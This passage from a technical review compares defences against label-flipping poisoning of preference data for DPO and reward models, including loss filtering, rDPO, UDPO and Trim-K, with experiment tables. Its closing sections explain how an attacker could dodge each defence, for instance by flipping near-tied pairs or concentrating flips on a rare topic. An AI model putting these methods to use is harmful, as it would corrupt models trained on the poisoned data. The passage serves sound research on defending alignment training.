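Each pair's pull on the model is then multiplied by a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. At $\beta'=1$, this weight is the probability the model gives the label. For the basil pair, the correct label has a DPO pull of 0.12 and a weight of 0.88, while the flipped label has a pull of 0.88 and a weight of 0.12. Both products are 0.105, so the flipped label pulls no harder than the correct one. A lower $\beta'$ discounts labels with low probability even more.

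Filtering by loss means training a model, deleting the pairs with the highest loss outright, and training again on the rest. A filter based on a clean model would catch nearly all flips chosen by DPO score, which raise the loss most. But the defender has no clean model, and attacks that flip nearly tied pairs raise the loss very little, which may be why a loss filter removed only part of RankPoison's effect.

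Both methods assume that most labels are correct. On the topic with 70 percent wrong labels, a model trained with plain DPO has a loss of 1.20 on the correct labels and 0.36 on the flipped ones, so the filter would delete the correct labels first.

Distributionally robust methods can also do the opposite and emphasise the pairs the model gets wrong. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train for the worst case among all datasets within a set distance of the real one. They want a model to perform well even when its users' preferences differ from the annotators', which is a different problem from false labels. One version, KLDPO, gives extra weight to pairs with a high loss. The other, WDPO, penalises a loss that changes sharply when the inputs change slightly.

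### Unbiased alignment

Wang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) propose one loss for both reward models and DPO:

$$-\log\frac{e^{t}+a}{e^{t}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed error rate. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of $(1-\eta)\sigma(t)+\eta\sigma(-t)$, the probability of seeing a label that may be wrong. The model fits the faulty labels while its reward gap describes the true preference.

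Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss in 2024 but set it aside because its average doesn't equal the clean DPO loss. Its minimum is still in the right place, and unlike rDPO it caps the loss of any one pair. At $a=0.8$, the value Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend for their rescaled version, a flipped label on the basil pair pulls about 1.2 times as hard as a correct one, compared with more than seven times in DPO.

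Overestimating $\eta$ is provably harmless if every pair has one right answer and no pair is more likely to be labelled wrongly than correctly. Under these conditions, a developer can set $\eta$ high. An attacker who flips chosen pairs breaks the second condition on those pairs.

The experiments flipped labels at random, on top of the errors already in the data. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained policy's answer to the SFT model's, for Llama-3.2-3B. HH is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, TL;DR consists of summaries of Reddit posts, and UDPO is the DPO version of the new loss.

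| Loss | HH, 0% flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO had the highest scores on HH, but this is partly because it started higher. When added flips rose from zero to 40 percent, rDPO lost the least on HH (3.6 points, compared with 5.2 for UDPO) and Dr. DPO lost the least on TL;DR (3.9, compared with 9.1).

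When no flips are added, the large advantage over DPO may come from correcting natural labelling errors, as the paper suggests. That explanation is doubtful on TL;DR, where IPO scored 86.5 without correcting for wrong labels. IPO limits the reward gaps, so part of the gain may come from avoiding overtraining during the three epochs.

The comparison also favours the methods with an extra setting, because each could use the best of three values at every flip rate, while DPO had one fixed configuration.

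On UltraFeedback with no added flips, UDPO scored 74.3 with Llama-3.1-8B and 60.6 with Qwen-3-8B, compared with 65.4 and 56.3 for DPO. These results show UDPO's effect on ordinary data but don't measure how well it resists attacks.

One experiment tested how flipped labels affect reinforcement learning with a reward model. On HH with Qwen-3-1.7B, flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered the policy's win rate from 55.0 to 48.5 with an ordinary reward model and from 60.3 to 56.5 with one trained using the new loss. Another experiment flipped labels more often on close pairs. At an average flip rate of 40 percent, UDPO's win rate was 68.0, five points lower than with evenly spread flips, while DPO's was about two points lower. Even this mild concentration seems to hurt UDPO's corrected loss more than DPO, though each result comes from a single run with a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

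### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues (October 2026) designed a defence for flips that an attacker has chosen. It doesn't try to find them. In a log-linear policy, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, and the length of that vector is the pair's flip-impact score:

$$s_i=\beta\,\|\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\|.$$

Swapping the two answers leaves this length unchanged, so an attacker can't alter a score by flipping the label. The defender computes all the scores before training. Trim-K then deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is meant to be at least the attacker's budget.

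Pairs with very different answers have high scores but may also be the most informative, so Soft-Trim-K keeps them at a lower weight. The pair ranked $r$ among the top $K$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. In the main experiment, with $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the top pair keeps 9 percent of its weight, the middle pair keeps 30 percent, and the last pair keeps nearly all of it.

The analysis splits the error in the gradient in the same way as the four runs split the damage. Let $F$ be the clean DPO loss, $F_D$ the defended loss on clean labels and $\tilde F_D$ the defended loss on attacked labels. Then

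$$\nabla\tilde F_D-\nabla F=\underbrace{(\nabla F_D-\nabla F)}_{\text{defence bias}}+\underbrace{(\nabla\tilde F_D-\nabla F_D)}_{\text{surviving attack bias}}.$$

For Trim-K, let $\delta$ be the highest score among the kept pairs and $S$ the sum of the deleted scores. The surviving attack bias is at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, and the defence bias is at most $(K\delta+S)/N$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 0.2 and the rest have a score of 0.05, with $K=100$. Without a defence, the attack can shift the gradient by up to 0.02. Trimming lowers this limit to 0.0056, but the bound on the defence bias is 0.025.

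The total is larger than the bound for an undefended model, and this isn't specific to the example. An undefended model's gradient shifts by at most $S/N$, and the bound for Trim-K adds the defence bias to that same term. These formulas therefore cannot prove that trimming helps. The true defence bias may be much smaller, and is zero if the deleted pairs have the same effect on training as the others, but calculating it requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank defences.

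### The same defences under random and targeted flips

The main experiment trained a log-linear policy with 384 features on 160,000 SHP pairs, of which 48,000 (30 percent) had flipped labels. The attacker chose which labels to flip at random, by the highest flip-impact score, or with BMP-A, the greedy method that steers training toward a target policy. The table gives the KL distance from the clean policy, so lower is better. "Penalty" means an added loss term that discourages moving the weights away from the reference model.

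| Defence | No attack | Random | Highest impact | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
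| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO is the best method under random flips and the worst under BMP-A, while WDPO is the reverse. Readers would therefore choose a different method depending on which attack a defence table reported, and an average of the two results would not show how well a method handles either attack.

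The rDPO defence failed badly. Policies trained with rDPO and Dr. DPO ended with weights 54 to 58 units from the clean policy's, farther than the attacker's target, which was 40.3 units away. This fits the topic example, in which the correction amplifies a false majority.

WDPO is less successful than its rank suggests. Its distance is about 0.1 in every column, including the one without an attack, so the defence itself causes nearly all of it. In this experiment, WDPO's penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so it holds back training whether the labels are true or false. A policy that ignored the labels completely would also have the same score in every column.

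The attacker's target is the mirror image of the clean policy, with the reference model at the midpoint. The target is 40.3 units from the clean policy, so the reference model is about 20.2 units from it. Under BMP-A, the best version of Trim-K, which uses the penalty, ended 21.2 units from the clean policy. By this rough measure, skipping preference training would have come slightly closer to the clean policy, so a defence table should include the starting model, without preference training, as a row.

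The penalty also accounts for most of the improvement under BMP-A. By itself, it lowers the KL distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowers it only to 0.118. Under the same attack, replacing Trim-K's choices with random deletions raised the distance by 0.009, so Trim-K's scores help a little. On clean or randomly flipped data, random deletions did slightly better than Trim-K's choices.

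The distances in the first column are zero because the defences were set to assume no attack. With $K$ left at 48,000 on clean data, the distance is 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Trim-K also scores 0.018 under the highest-impact attack, because it deletes every flipped pair and only the defence bias remains. rDPO has no comparable figure because every clean-data run set its assumed flip rate to zero.

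Recall, the share of flipped labels a defence deletes, predicts little here about whether the defence improves the policy. Trim-K deleted 30 percent of the random flips, exactly the share expected by chance, and slightly improved the policy. It deleted 42 percent of the BMP-A flips but made the policy worse, because it also deleted 27,768 correctly labelled pairs that opposed the attack.

Even the 42 percent is close to chance. In 35,256 of the pairs, the two answers have identical features, probably because a long prompt fills the 256 tokens that the feature model reads. Flipping those pairs changes nothing, and BMP-A avoids them. Deleting 48,000 of the remaining pairs at random would catch about 38 percent of the flips.

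### Smaller attacks and a wrongly guessed budget

Most published attacks flip far fewer than 30% of labels. Yang and colleagues also ran BMP-A at smaller budgets on 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, with three seeds. Each cell gives two distances from the clean policy, first for undefended DPO and then for Trim-K with the penalty. These distances cover only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those for the main experiment.

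| Dataset | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.110 / 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.120 / 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.027 | 0.049 / 0.029 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

With 5 percent of labels flipped, the defence moves the policy at least twice as far as the undefended attack does. The defence clearly helps only when at least 20 percent are flipped. The small attacks may be weaker than they could be, though, because they are the first steps of the 30 percent attack and are still directed at its distant target. An attacker with 300 flips would do better to pick a nearer target.

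A real defender also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, trimming discards useful pairs. One test used a true budget of 20 percent and guesses from 0 to 32 percent. On SHP, the distance for Trim-K with the penalty hardly changed, going from 0.039 to 0.036. On HH-RLHF, raising the guess without the penalty increased the distance from 0.082 to 0.110.

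Yang and colleagues then picked the guess that brought each policy closest to the clean one on a validation set. For the two methods without the penalty, the best choice in 16 of 18 cases was not to trim. With the penalty, it was usually 32 percent, the highest value available. The number of flipped labels therefore can't be inferred from the best setting. A defender couldn't find the best setting this way anyway, because doing so requires the clean policy.

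All these results are for log-linear policies on frozen features. The only nonlinear test used a network with 272 weights, also on frozen features. At 30 percent flips, the network's distance was 0.213 without a defence, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recomputing the flip-impact scores during training lowered the distance with both defences to 0.106. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained real language models with up to 14 billion parameters, but did not use targeted flips. PoisonBench tested rDPO on Llama-2-7b against deliberately chosen flips tied to a trigger, and rDPO barely helped.

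### Attackers who know the defence

None of the three attacks on Trim-K is adapted to the defence, though adapting one would be easy. The scores don't depend on the labels, so an attacker who knows the features and $K$ can work out which pairs the defender will delete and flip only the others. In the main experiment, all 48,000 flips would survive among the 112,000 remaining pairs, raising the share of false labels from 30 to 43 percent. The bounds still apply, because they hold for every set of at most $K$ flips, but nobody has measured the damage from such an attack.

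An attacker can exploit a loss filter's weakness by flipping the labels on near-ties. The weakness of rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO is that an attacker can concentrate the flips on one topic until its false labels outnumber its correct ones. This takes few flips if the topic is rare.

In a fair test, the evaluator first fixes the defence and its settings, then gives the attacker a full description and lets them choose the flips again. The attacker shouldn't know the random seed, which a real defender can keep secret. The table should show this result beside the original attack's, since the difference measures how much of the protection depends on secrecy. The evaluator should also test each attack with flip budgets below and above the defender's guess, $K$, because an attacker who knows $K$ has no reason to stay within it.
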